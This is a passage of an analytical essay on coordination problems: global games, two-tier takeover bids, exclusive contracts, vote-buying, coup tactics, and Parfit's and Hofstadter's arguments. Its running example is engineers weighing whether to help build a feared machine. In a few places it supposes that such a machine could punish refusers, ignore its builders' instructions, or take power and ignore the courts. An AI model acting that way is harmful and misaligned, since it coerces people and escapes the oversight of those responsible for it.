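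Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain this with an example in which two players each decide whether to invest. A player who invests gets θ if the other invests too, and θ − 1 if the other doesn't. A player who stays out gets 0. If both players know θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both to invest and also for both to stay out. Now suppose each player sees only her own estimate of θ, which has a small random error.

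- A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out, whatever she thinks the other will do.
- A player whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is almost an even chance that the other's is below 0. She expects to lose nearly 1/2 by investing, so she stays out too.
- This extends the range of estimates at which people stay out, and the same reasoning then applies to someone just above the new limit.
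- From the other end, a player whose estimate is above 1 always invests, so a player just below 1 does too, and so on downwards.

The two chains meet at 1/2, so a player invests if their estimate is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below, however small the errors are. When θ is 0.3, for example, both stay out, although each would gain 0.3 if both invested.

With many players, someone whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff is equally likely to hold any rank among the players' estimates, so every number of people on either side of the cutoff is equally likely. This justifies the earlier test for the engineers better than ignorance does. According to Morris and Shin, a player who assumes that every share of the others is equally likely to invest will make the same choice as one who has worked through the whole chain of reasoning. They offer this as a short cut for finding the answer and don't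 suppose that it describes how people think.

Suppose that each engineer has her own slightly inaccurate estimate of H. Anyone who puts it above about 4,100 refuses whatever the others do, which starts one chain of reasoning. The other chain can start only if the machine might benefit an engineer by more than about 830, enough that she would help even if no one else did. If so, the chains meet at about 1,640, and since H is really 1,000, all hundred engineers help. If everyone is sure that the machine would do harm, the second chain can't start, and refusal by everyone remains an equilibrium. The theory therefore predicts disaster for the engineers only if they can't rule out that the machine would be a great benefit. People often disagree about this in the case of AI, and followers of a would-be dictator certainly do.

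A unique equilibrium also lets researchers test the theory against historical records. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, a 2026 paper, turns a global game about overthrowing a government into a statistical model of coups.

### Public information

The uniqueness result depends on people having mostly private information. A public signal, such as a speech or an opinion poll, tells each person something about θ and also something about what everyone else has just heard. Morris and Shin worked out when this brings back more than one equilibrium. If σ is the typical error in a private estimate and τ the typical error in the public one, the investment game has a single equilibrium whenever:

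**(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π**

The right side is about 6.3. If both errors are 0.5, the left side is 2.7 and there is one equilibrium. If both are 0.25, the left side is 10.7 and there can be several. Making private and public information more accurate by the same proportion can therefore make a self-fulfilling prophecy possible again.

Even when there is only one equilibrium, public news influences people more than its content alone would justify. Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's study of Super Bowl advertising, which found that the advertisers who pay its exceptionally high price per viewer tend to sell things that people want more if others buy them, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer, rather than things like batteries. These advertisers want each viewer to know that others are watching. By the same reasoning, a televised prediction that a dictator will win should recruit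 more helpers than the same prediction told to each person privately.

Critics have argued that real crises nearly always have a public signal, because people produce one by acting. In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning added a financial market to a global game. Everyone can see the market price, which combines the traders' private information. The price becomes more informative as that information improves, and they found that several equilibria are certain to exist once the errors in private information are small. The share price of a company building a feared machine might have this effect, as might bookmakers' odds on a would-be dictator. Morris and Shin (2007) listed this among recent criticisms in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, along with the more basic criticism that arguments about the precision of private and public signals are hard to settle if we don't know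 what those signals are in real life.

Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026) proved in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* that intervention by a hidden defender can also bring back several equilibria, even without a public signal. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) explains that if players have more than two options, their best responses may cycle, in which case the chain of reasoning never reaches a conclusion.

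The theory of global games is therefore more useful for showing how fragile trust can be than for predicting what a particular group will do. An engineer who reads that there is only one equilibrium should check how much she and her colleagues rely on the same public information, because that result can fail when they rely on it heavily.

### What people do in experiments

In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known experiment on trust in large groups, *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a whole number from 1 to 7. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned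 only 10 cents.

In the first round, 31 percent of the students chose 7 and 2 percent chose 1. But one cautious person is enough to worsen the result for a whole group, and the others lowered their own numbers in response. By the tenth round, 72 percent chose 1. When students played the same game repeatedly in fixed pairs, most pairs ended up at 7.

Much of the difference comes from distrust thresholds. In a simplified version where students can choose only 7 or 1, a student does better with 7 if the chance that everyone else will choose it is above 50 percent. With one partner, she can tolerate up to a 50 percent chance that he will choose 1, but with 15 others who choose independently, she can tolerate less than a 5 percent chance for each. The engineers' position is easier because a few helpers don't ruin the outcome for those who refuse.

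Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested global games in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Groups of 15 people chose repeatedly between a safe payment and a risky one, which they received only if enough of the group also chose it. The larger the risky payment was, the fewer people had to choose it. In some sessions everyone saw its exact size, and in others each person saw only a private hint that could be slightly wrong. In both kinds of session, most people took the risk when the payment seemed to be above some cutoff, as in the theory. With public information, they took it more readily than with private hints and more readily than the theory predicts. Taking the risk together was better for the group, so shared information supported trust in this experiment. Public information also didn't make outcomes noticeably harder to predict, although the theory allows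 several equilibria in that case.

Experimenters have since considered what participants know about each other's information. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) reports an experiment with 606 students at Purdue University, who all read that everyone in the session would get the same instructions. The paper cites earlier evidence that such common information matters in coordination games.

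People also cooperate in some stag hunts where risk dominance predicts that they won't. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2021), by Pedro Dal Bó, Guillaume Fréchette and Jeongbin Kim, combines data from eight earlier experiments with a new one. A majority sometimes hunted the stag when the hare was risk dominant, and sometimes failed to when the stag was. Still, stag hunting was more common when it could withstand more distrust. This suggests that the engineers would be more likely to refuse if the shared harm were 2,000, when refusing can withstand up to 57 percent distrust, than if it were 1,000, when the limit is 37 percent, though neither figure is enough to predict what they would do.

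## Check whether the feared party can make offers now

A hostile bidder or a would-be dictator already exists and can make offers. By promising to treat helpers better than refusers, such a party can give people who expect it to succeed a reason to help it. The offer can work even if everyone who receives it wants the party to fail. The machine that the hundred engineers fear doesn't exist yet, so it can do nothing to raise their distrust of one another.

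### A two-tier takeover bid

Suppose thousands of small shareholders own a company whose shares are worth 100 each. A bidder offers 95 for the first 51 percent of the shares. Once it has that majority, it will force through a merger that pays 70 for the rest. If shareholders hand over, or *tender*, more than 51 percent, the bidder buys the same fraction of each person's tendered shares at 95 and the remainder at 70. If they tender less than 51 percent, the bid fails and the bidder returns the shares.

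| Share of the company tendered | Average value to someone who tenders | Value to someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 51% | 100 | 100 |
| 51% | 95 | 70 |
| 60% | 91.25 | 70 |
| 80% | 85.94 | 70 |
| 100% | 82.75 | 70 |

A shareholder too small to affect the result never loses by tendering, and she gains if the bid succeeds. If all shareholders reason this way, they all tender and receive 0.51 × 95 + 0.49 × 70 = 82.75 on average for shares worth 100. The bidder makes 17.25 on each share without improving the company, and would still profit if its plans reduced their value to 85.

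An engineer who helps gives up 5 whether or not the machine ever exists, so she needs to expect about 37 others to help before she joins them. A shareholder gets her shares back if the bid fails, so any chance of success is reason enough to tender. Everyone refusing is still an equilibrium, because one small tender doesn't change the outcome, but it breaks down if shareholders have the slightest doubt that the others will refuse.

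A shareholder loses by tendering only if her shares take the total to exactly 51 percent. She then gets 95 when she could have kept 100. If the bid would have succeeded without her, tendering gains her at least 12.75. She should therefore tender unless her chance of being decisive is more than about two and a half times the chance that the bid succeeds anyway. Only the owner of a large block needs to consider this possibility, because a few shares among millions are very unlikely to be decisive.

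### Remedies for the pressure to tender

In *The Pressure to Tender* (1987), the legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk studied how such bids distort shareholders' choices and proposed a way to correct the problem. A shareholder must decide whether she wants the bid to succeed and whether she wants to have tendered if it does. In the example, she wants the bid to fail but wants to have tendered if it succeeds, and the bidder counts only the tenders.

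A vote can separate the two decisions. In 2002 Bebchuk argued that shareholders could choose freely if hostile bidders had to win a shareholder vote. For instance, the form for tendering shares could include a box for approving the bid, and the bid would go through only if the owners of most of the shares ticked it. A shareholder could then tender to protect herself and still vote against the bid. Everyone in the example would vote no, so the bid would fail and their shares would still be worth 100.

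American law relied more on company directors. The federal Williams Act of 1968 regulates the timing of tender offers and what bidders must disclose. In 1982 a lawyer invented the *poison pill*, which typically lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount if the bidder's stake passes a set limit. This makes a hostile bid too expensive to pursue unless the directors withdraw the pill. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on Mesa Petroleum's two-tier bid for the oil company Unocal, and allowed directors to resist a bid that threatened the company as long as their response was proportionate.

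Directors can bargain for all the shareholders at once, but they may also resist a good offer to keep their jobs. A bidder can still ask shareholders to elect new directors who will withdraw the pill. Bebchuk thought that boards should have no veto once shareholders could choose freely. He and Robert Jackson later asked whether the state rules that allow the pill conflict with the Williams Act. *A Response to Bebchuk and Jackson's Toward a Constitutional Review* (2014) dismissed this as part of an "extreme and eccentric campaign" against control by directors.

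A vote protects shareholders from a bid that makes them worse off, but it doesn't get them a good price. Bubb, Catan and Spamann (2024), in *Shareholder Rights and the Bargaining Structure in Control Transactions*, point out that scattered shareholders cannot make counteroffers. Shareholders might vote to accept 101 for shares that the bidder could make worth 130, because rejecting the offer would leave them with shares worth 100. Bubb and colleagues therefore examine how managers' legal duties could strengthen the shareholders' bargaining position.

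The pressure to tender is not irresistible. Some bids have failed even though the company's managers did not oppose them.

### Contracts that keep a rival out

A seller can use similar pressure to protect a monopoly. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) gives the example of a monopolist with 100 customers and a possible rival that needs at least 15 of them to produce efficiently. The monopolist asks customers to sign a contract promising not to buy from anyone else. If 86 sign, only 14 remain, so the rival stays out and everyone keeps paying the monopoly price.

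Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago had argued that no monopolist could afford this. A monopoly price costs customers more than it earns the seller, so the seller could not compensate them and still profit. In one of Rasmusen and colleagues' examples, a monopoly earns the seller 10 from each of 100 customers and costs each customer 14. If the seller needs 90 of them to sign, fully compensating those 90 costs 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn.

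But a customer who expects the others to sign doesn't need compensation. Her refusal would not bring in the rival, so she loses nothing by signing. If she expects the others to refuse, she does better to refuse too. The customers are in a stag hunt, and the seller can try to influence what they expect, for example by setting a deadline too short for them to consult each other. The offer may also persuade them that others will sign, since they know the seller gains nothing from making it unless enough people do.

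The seller may do even better by approaching customers publicly, one at a time. Suppose it has paid 70 of them 14 each, or 980. It would then be willing to pay another 280 for the last 20 signatures it needs, because they would protect profits of 300 from the remaining 30 customers. Those 30 can foresee this, so the next ten sign for nothing, since refusing would not stop the seller. Rasmusen and colleagues concluded that even the first 70 would sign for nothing once everyone could foresee how the process would end.

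In 2000 Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected the analysis by distinguishing more carefully between sellers that must offer every customer the same terms and sellers that can pay some customers more than others. The first kind depends on customers failing to coordinate, but the second may succeed even if they coordinate perfectly. Suppose the monopoly is worth 1,000 to the seller and costs each of 100 customers 11, and the seller needs 86 of them to sign. Compensating all 100 would cost 1,100, but paying 86 of them slightly more than 11 each costs about 946 and leaves a profit of about 54. Those 86 have no selfish reason to join a general refusal, and the other 14 each lose 11 uncompensated.

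*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2008) tested these ideas in a laboratory. When buyers could talk to each other, even without making binding promises, exclusive contracts became less effective and sellers offered better terms. But exclusion became more common when sellers could also make different offers to different buyers, and sellers were more likely to try to divide buyers who could communicate. Talking is therefore a good defence against a seller that relies on buyers' mistrust of each other, but it works less well if the seller buys off some of them.

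The evidence from real markets is less clear. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) welcomed the correction but acknowledged that their theory still needed testing and did not fit the facts of three leading Supreme Court cases on exclusive dealing. They also accepted that such contracts often have legitimate purposes. Fumagalli and Motta showed that the theory fails if the customers are businesses that compete fiercely. A business that stayed free to buy from the rival could undercut those that had signed, and would grow until its orders alone were enough to bring the rival into the market, so each business would rather stay free and none would sign.

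### Bribes that cost almost nothing

Talking doesn't help against some offers. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that an outsider can control a committee at virtually no cost by paying more for decisive votes. An earlier version (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of a property developer who offers three neighbours a terrible price for a green space. The sale needs two of their three votes.

Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour 100. The developer promises each of them 0.01 for a yes vote, plus 100 if that vote is decisive. The table shows one neighbour's result.

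| How many of the other two vote yes | She votes no | She votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.01 |
| One | 0 | 0.01 |
| Both | −100 | −99.99 |

In the middle row, a yes vote costs her 100 and earns her 100.01. Voting yes is therefore 0.01 better in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes. None of their votes is decisive, because the other two already make a majority. The developer keeps every promise and pays 0.03 in total, while the neighbours lose 300 between them.

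The offer has turned their vote into a prisoner's dilemma. Even if they agree beforehand to vote no, each does better by breaking the agreement, so they need some other protection. Dal Bó's analysis lets us compare what the developer would have to pay under different rules.

| Rule | Approximate cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Three neighbours vote openly and two votes are enough | 0 |
| One neighbour decides for all three | 100 |
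| Three neighbours vote secretly and two votes are enough | 200 |
| All three neighbours must agree | 300 |

A secret ballot helps because the developer can't tell whose vote was decisive. But members of parliament who vote in secret don't have to answer to the public for taking bribes, so Dal Bó thinks secrecy suits general elections better than legislatures. Letting committee members demand unanimity after they have heard the offers also protects them. They could also agree to punish anyone who votes yes, if they have a way to enforce the agreement. Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties may partly serve this purpose.

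A buyer who can't reward decisive votes may still win cheaply if committee members don't know each other's preferences. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, considered three members, each of whom would lose an amount between 0 and 1 if a proposal passed. All amounts are equally likely, and each member knows only his own. The proposal needs two votes to pass. To be certain of winning by bribing only two members, the buyer must offer each 1, for a total of 2. Bribing all three costs only about 0.89.

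The third bribe lowers the price because it makes each member less likely to be decisive. If members vote yes whenever their loss would be below some cutoff v, the chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes is 2v(1 − v). A member whose loss is v expects to lose v × 2v(1 − v) by voting yes. This expected loss is at most 8/27, or about 0.3, when v is 2/3, so a slightly larger bribe persuades everybody. The buyer pays just over 8/9 in total, although the three members together lose 1.5 on average. Louis-Sidois and Musolff note that shareholders who expect a takeover to succeed anyway may likewise sell cheaply.

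Dal Bó cites American data in which some interest groups received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent on influence. Cheap bribes of this sort might explain part of that return, but the data don't show how the groups got their results. Rival buyers would also push up the price of bribes, unless getting involved cost them something too.

### Coups and the appearance of certain victory

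Unlike a bidder, who offers money, people leading a coup may have little to offer except a place on the winning side. For his book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. In the book, he looks closely at seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

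Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each soldier wants to do what the others are doing. An officer who backs the losing side risks his own life and his men's, so he may support a coup he would rather see fail, or obey a president he would like to remove. For soldiers who dislike the plotters but don't want to fight them, this is close to a stag hunt, in which resisting is worthwhile only if enough others resist. The plotters try to convince them that resistance is already hopeless.

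Coup plotters often seize a radio station early on. In remarks to the *New York Times* quoted by the Kellogg Institute, Singh explained that they say "We've already won" rather than that they could win with the listeners' support, and that this claim gets them the support they need. He told GZERO Media, in *Why Juan Guaidó's coup failed*, that such broadcasts are aimed at the armed forces rather than the public. A soldier who doesn't believe the announcement may still fall into line because he thinks other soldiers will believe it.

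A broadcast can do this because everyone who hears it knows that others are hearing it too, like a public signal in a global game. Singh thinks social media works less well, according to an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019). At about five one morning in 2019, the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó used Twitter to call on the armed forces to join him. An officer who read the message had little idea how many other officers had seen it.

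*Power Lies Trembling*, a review of Singh's book and two others, retells several of his cases. Jerry Rawlings, a low-ranking member of the Ghanaian armed forces, took power with fewer than a dozen armed troops. The government helped him by broadcasting warnings about him and pleading with people not to cooperate, which made it look weak. By contrast, the Soviet coup of 1991 had the support of almost all senior members of the government. But the plotters let Boris Yeltsin reach the Russian parliament, where he made defiant speeches while his allies spread rumours that the coup was collapsing. The plotters had surrounded him with overwhelming force, but they argued among themselves and lost their nerve.

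Meetings can have the same effect as broadcasts. If a few generals at a meeting confidently support a coup and then ask for objections, everyone else may stay silent. Each silent general then sees that nobody has objected. The coup can go ahead even if most people in the room oppose it.

### Rival explanations of coups

Singh contrasts his theory with two older ones. On one view, a coup is like an election and succeeds if enough people are unhappy with the government. On the other, it is like a battle that the stronger side wins. If either view were right, a claim of certain victory would matter much less than it does in Singh's theory.

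In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz found Singh's theory valuable but doubted some of his evidence. In the failed Turkish coup of 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, a private news channel and a newspaper. In Ghana in 1967, plotters gained control of the messages reaching the army, but officers loyal to the government still arrested them. She suggested that grievances may come first, because plotters can broadcast a convincing message only if soldiers or the public already think the government is illegitimate.

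In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh called the Turkish coup attempt a textbook failure because plotters need to shut down the stations they aren't using. This is reasonable, since President Erdoğan called on the public to resist in a live television interview. But if every failure after a broadcast counts as a badly managed broadcast, the theory is hard to test. *Power Lies Trembling* also notes that Singh makes few predictions in advance, and suggests that all three theories describe part of what happens.

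Singh's statistics can't easily separate them either. He found that coups by low-ranking soldiers were more likely to fail, which he attributed to their difficulty convincing others that they would win. But generals also command more troops, so a theory based on military strength would predict the same pattern.

Some rulers protect themselves from coups by counterbalancing, which means setting up other armed forces alongside the army. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that this makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. De Bruin concluded that the extra forces work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. If coordination were all that mattered, they should work mainly by making it harder for soldiers to act together. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* distinguishes an army's willingness to remove a leader from its ability to do so. A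 ruler who spends generously on the army may make it both more contented and more capable.

Plotters who claim that victory is certain can win over people who would join if enough others did, but not soldiers who will resist whatever the others do. The plotters therefore need many potential joiners and few determined opponents. Grievances and military strength help determine the size of each group, and expectations can decide the outcome when neither group is clearly large enough.

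### When the feared agent does not exist yet

Bidders, bribers and plotters can approach the people whose help they need. They also need to find out who helped and to make their promises believable. Dal Bó states that the developer must see how each neighbour voted, and that the neighbours must believe she will pay. He thinks this belief is most natural when the briber expects to deal with many committees over the years and wants a reputation for keeping promises.

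| Feared party | Can it make an offer now? | Can it tell who helped? | Why might it keep its promises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bidder | Yes | Yes, from the tendered shares | Courts enforce the contract |
| Briber | Yes | Only if it can see the votes | It wants a good reputation |
| Coup plotters | Yes | Often | They will need supporters later |
| Machine nobody has built | No | Only from records that people leave | Only if its builders make it do so |

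The acausal threat was an attempt to influence people without making them an offer. Otherwise, people who want the machine built have to make the offers themselves. They can announce that it is inevitable, as plotters do, and pay helpers before it exists.

For the hundred engineers, a small amount of money would be enough. An engineer who helps alone loses 11, and each other helper makes joining 0.3 more attractive. Promoters could publicly promise the first engineer slightly more than 11, the second slightly more than 10.7, and so on. Each would then do better by helping, even if nobody after her helped. After 37 such offers, the other 63 engineers would join without a bonus. The promoters would pay about 207 in total, although the machine would leave each engineer 605 worse off, before any bonus.

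These payments are so small because the engineers believe that the machine will treat refusers worse by 50. The promoters can promise this but can't guarantee it. They may fail to build the machine as they intended, or someone else may take over the project and change the design. The machine might also become powerful enough to ignore its instructions. If the engineers thought the promise had a one in three chance of being kept, each other engineer who helped would make joining only 0.1 more attractive. The promoters would then have to pay all hundred engineers, at a total cost of about 605.

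An engineer should therefore separate what the promoters will give her now from what they say the machine will do later. A salary already in her bank account doesn't depend on the machine's behaviour. Shares in the company are less secure, because they may be worthless if the machine takes power and ignores the courts. A promise that the machine will reward those who helped it is even less secure, since the people making it may by then have no more control over the machine than she has.

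The promoters also can't copy the most effective part of the two-tier bid, which is returning the shares if the bid fails. They can't give an engineer back the years she spent on the project. They could promise her compensation if the machine is never built, but a failed project may have no money left to pay it.

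## Ask what follows if others reason the same way

An engineer who would help build a feared machine because she expects it anyway can ask what happens if her 99 colleagues reason the same way. This question raises three objections that people often confuse. The first is that the machine is coming only because the engineers help, so its arrival depends on what they do. The second is that people who all follow the inevitability argument end up worse off than if they had all ignored it. The third is that her own refusal would be evidence that people like her are refusing too. She can accept the first two objections and still have a selfish reason to help, but the third, if sound, can remove that reason.

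### What is coming whatever "we" do

If one engineer refuses while the rest help, the machine's chance of existing falls from 60 to 59.4 percent, but if all hundred refuse, it falls to zero. Each engineer is therefore nearly right to think "it is coming whatever I do", but the hundred would be wrong to think "it is coming whatever we do". The two claims are easy to confuse when someone addresses a group. If a manager tells a meeting of all hundred that the machine will probably exist whether or not they join, that is true if only one of them refuses but false if they all do.

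The size of the mistake depends on who "we" are. If 37 of the hundred are enthusiasts who will work on the machine regardless, it has a 22.2 percent chance of existing even if the 63 reluctant engineers all refuse. If they all help, the chance rises by 37.8 points to 60 percent. The reluctant engineers would therefore be wrong to say that the machine will probably exist whatever they do, though their refusal wouldn't be certain to stop it. Anyone who says that a feared agent is inevitable should say which group supposedly can't prevent it, and estimate the chance that it will exist without that group's help.

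This gives a single engineer no selfish reason to refuse, because she doesn't decide for the others. It matters more to a union or a government, which can decide for many people. A government that could stop all hundred engineers cannot justify letting them continue by pointing out that each one is replaceable.

### Worse off by their own standards

Parfit called a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each person will achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had. Self-interest is such a theory in the prisoner's dilemma.

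Engineers who treat the inevitability argument as a rule that they should help are in a similar position. Each wants to lose as little as possible, but when they all follow the rule, each loses 605 on average.

This can happen even if the engineers aren't selfish. Parfit noted that such dilemmas also arise when people act for their families or others they love. Suppose the machine would punish the children of refusers, and each engineer thinks she should protect her own child first. If they all help for this reason, every child faces an expected harm of 600 from a machine that would not have existed if they had all refused.

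Parfit's definition is narrower than it first appears, though. He considered a looser one but rejected it because of coordination problems, in which several outcomes can be acceptable under the same theory. The engineers' stag hunt is such a problem because it has two equilibria. Self-interest is compatible with the better outcome but does not direct the engineers to it. Parfit called such a theory indeterminate, and thought this a less serious objection than self-defeat.

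So on the stricter definition, "help, because it is coming" is self-defeating, but "help if enough others will" is not. The bonus of 12 changes this by turning the engineers' game into a prisoner's dilemma, where self-interest itself is self-defeating.

### Whether self-defeat refutes the argument

Parfit did not think self-defeat alone refutes a theory of self-interest. A second group of a hundred engineers might be offered the same bonus and all refuse. They could point out that they are better off than the helpers, even in selfish terms. The helpers could answer that each refuser is still doing worse for herself than she could, and is lucky that her colleagues refused too. Self-interest is a theory about what each person should do, not about what policy is good for a group. Parfit added that self-interested people choosing a code to teach in schools would vote against teaching self-interest.

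Without the bonus, the helpers can no longer give this answer. When a refuser's colleagues all refuse, refusing is also best for her, since helping alone would leave her 11 worse off. Nobody in her group is being foolish or generous. The two groups differ only in what their members expected of one another.

The philosopher Mark Budolfson argues in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (edited by Campbell and Torpman, 2024) that every plausible theory, including every plausible moral theory, is sometimes collectively self-defeating. In one of his cases, 1,000 people in separate booths choose between A and B. If all choose A, each gets 99 units of good, and if all choose B, each gets 100. If they are divided, those who chose A get 10 and those who chose B lose 100,000. Everyone can see that it would be best if all chose B, but each should choose A, because even one cautious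 person choosing A would make B disastrous for those who chose it.

A defender of Parfit could call this another case of indeterminacy, since people who all chose B would also be acting correctly. Budolfson replies that a theory has to guide people before they choose, when everyone can foresee that the others will play safe. If he is right, the inevitability argument can also lead people to the worse outcome in a stag hunt, provided they can already foresee that everyone will help. But sound advice could then do the same, so this could not show that the argument is unsound.

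Another of his cases involves something like a feared agent. Aliens force every family on Earth to choose whether to cooperate or defect. If all cooperate, life goes on as before. If even one defects, the aliens will destroy the Earth in a year, and until then give the defectors a wonderful life and the cooperators a miserable one. With a billion families, some are bound to defect, so a family that cooperates suffers for nothing. Budolfson concludes that it would be wrong to sacrifice one's family in this way.

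The engineers are in a better position than these families. Even if each family had only a one-in-a-billion chance of defecting, all billion would cooperate only about 37 percent of the time. But an engineer does better by refusing even if 36 of her colleagues help. Her refusal also does some good however many others help, because it makes the machine less likely. If 60 others are helping, joining them reduces her own loss by 7 and increases her other colleagues' combined loss by about 606. Budolfson's argument can defend her against the charge that she reasons badly about her own interests, but his case for sparing one's own family depends on the sacrifice being futile, and refusing to help would not be futile.

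### When one person's choice matches another's

The objection from correlated choices applies even if an engineer cares only about herself. Suppose she knows that 60 of her colleagues will help create the agent regardless of what she decides. Of the other 39, some reason so much like her that their choices will match hers, and the rest will refuse.

| Colleagues whose choices match hers | Expected loss if she refuses | Expected loss if she helps | Better choice |
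|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 378 | 371 | Help |
| 1 | 378 | 377 | Help |
| 2 | 378 | 383 | Refuse |
| 10 | 378 | 431 | Refuse |
| 39 | 378 | 605 | Refuse |

With no matching colleagues, helping is better by 7. Each matching colleague adds 6 to the loss she can expect if she helps, so two are enough to make refusing better. More generally, if m colleagues help independently and k match her, helping is better when:

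**0.3m > 11 + 6k**

If two colleagues match her, helping is better only when at least 77 others help independently. If three match her, helping isn't better even when all the other 96 help.

Refusing can be better even if her colleagues' choices match hers only loosely. Suppose she expects 60 others to help if she refuses. If her helping is a sign that each of her 99 colleagues is 1.2 percentage points more likely to help, refusing is already slightly better.

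The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) argued for cooperation on similar grounds in a column first published in June 1983, and called this way of thinking *superrationality*. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains it with a game for 20 people who cannot communicate. A player who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and a player who defects gives herself $5. If all cooperate, each gets $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43. Defecting is dominant because it earns a player $5 more whatever the others do, but the organiser has told the players that he chose them because they think alike about such problems. A player who believes him can expect the others to do whatever she does, so she compares $38 with $5 and cooperates.

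A weaker resemblance would also be enough. Cooperating costs her $5. If her cooperating is evidence that each of the other 19 is more likely to cooperate, she can expect $38 times the increase in probability in return, so she should cooperate if that increase is above about 13 percentage points. The engineer needs much less correlation than this to decide against helping, because helping gains her so little.

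Hofstadter wrote that the argument "Whatever I do, so will everyone else do" expresses a faith that reasoning is universal among rational thinkers, and is "not an endorsement of any mystical kind of causality", in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Hofstadter's Superrationality* (gwern, 2012). In his view, one player's decision does not cause the others' decisions. If reasoning leads her to cooperate, and the others reason as she does, it will lead them to cooperate too.

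### Evidence about others and influence over them

A causal decision theorist accepts this evidence and still tells the engineer to help. Suppose that, besides the 60 colleagues who help regardless, two make the same choice she does. If those two help, she loses 390.6 by refusing and 383 by helping. If they refuse, she loses 378 by refusing and 371 by helping. Helping is better by at least 7 in both cases, and her choice doesn't affect what her colleagues do. The table compares 383 with 378, which come from different cases.

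An evidential theorist answers that engineers who follow the causal advice and help in this situation predictably lose more. In groups of three who think alike, those who refuse lose 378 each and those who help lose 383 each. The causal theorist can also predict this, but says that the refusers are in a better situation and have wasted part of their advantage by refusing.

Causal and evidential theorists disagree less in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a causal theorist also wants to refuse if enough others will. Suppose all hundred engineers think alike and one of them, a causal theorist, is undecided. She should think the others are as likely to help as she is. If she thinks she has a 20 percent chance of helping, she expects about 20 of the others to help. That is below the tipping point, so she leans further towards refusing, which makes her more confident that they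 will refuse too. If she starts at 50 percent, she expects about 50 helpers, and the same reasoning leads her towards helping. The outcome for causal theorists who think alike therefore depends on their initial expectations. An evidential theorist in her place would compare a loss of 605 if she helps with no loss if she refuses, so she would refuse whatever her initial expectations were.

It is less clear how strongly real people's decisions are correlated. When Hofstadter tried a game of this kind on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected and only 6 cooperated. Oesterheld, who accepts superrationality, thinks it has few implications for dealings between people on Earth. We usually have other evidence about how people behave and think, so we learn less about their choices from our own. If the engineer has seen 60 signed contracts and 39 written refusals, she learns nothing new about her colleagues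 from her own decision.

The reasoning that settles the choice has to match. Sharing a workplace or a fear is not enough, either. If she refuses because Hofstadter persuaded her, she learns something about colleagues who have thought about his argument, but very little about those who would take the job without thinking. Still, with 60 independent helpers, she needs only two colleagues who reason as she does. The objection from correlation is strongest when people decide privately, at about the same time and for the same reasons.

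This objection fails if the engineers do not reason alike, but the other two remain. Even if one joins out of fear and another out of habit, their combined help still creates the machine and leaves them worse off than if they had all refused.

### What if everyone did the same?

A follower of Kant would ask whether the engineer could rationally want everyone to act as she does. This test resembles superrationality, but it doesn't depend on predicting what her colleagues will do, so it applies even if they are nothing like her. It gives her a moral reason to refuse, which may conflict with her own interests.

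Parfit thought that the test always has an answer in a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody could rationally want everyone to make the selfish choice. Elsewhere the test needs refining, since nobody could want either everyone or no one to practise medicine. Like Glover, Parfit saw that the test does not restrain people who think their own contributions make no difference, but the engineers' contributions do make a difference.

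Hofstadter's column contains a puzzle that resembles the one about medicine. An oil trillionaire promises a fortune to one of 20 people, but only if exactly one of them sends him a telegram. The best rule they can all follow is to send a telegram with a probability of one in 20, which gives a 38 percent chance that exactly one arrives. Asking what everyone should do therefore need not lead everyone to do the same thing.

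Another difficulty arises if the rule depends on what other people are doing. Suppose the rule is "help only if at least 37 others are helping". An engineer could want everyone to adopt it, because if nobody has started helping, nobody will. But if the engineers are already helping and all expect each other to continue, they will keep helping under the same rule. Everyone follows the rule in both cases, so the test gives the engineers no way to get from one outcome to the other.

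According to Budolfson, Parfit later considered the principle that people should follow the rules that would be best if everyone followed them. The principle makes an exception when others have broken those rules, and people should then do whatever is best given what the others have done. If "best" means best for all the engineers together, this exception does not excuse them, because each additional helper increases their total expected loss no matter how many have already joined. The exception would excuse a family facing Budolfson's aliens after another family had defected.

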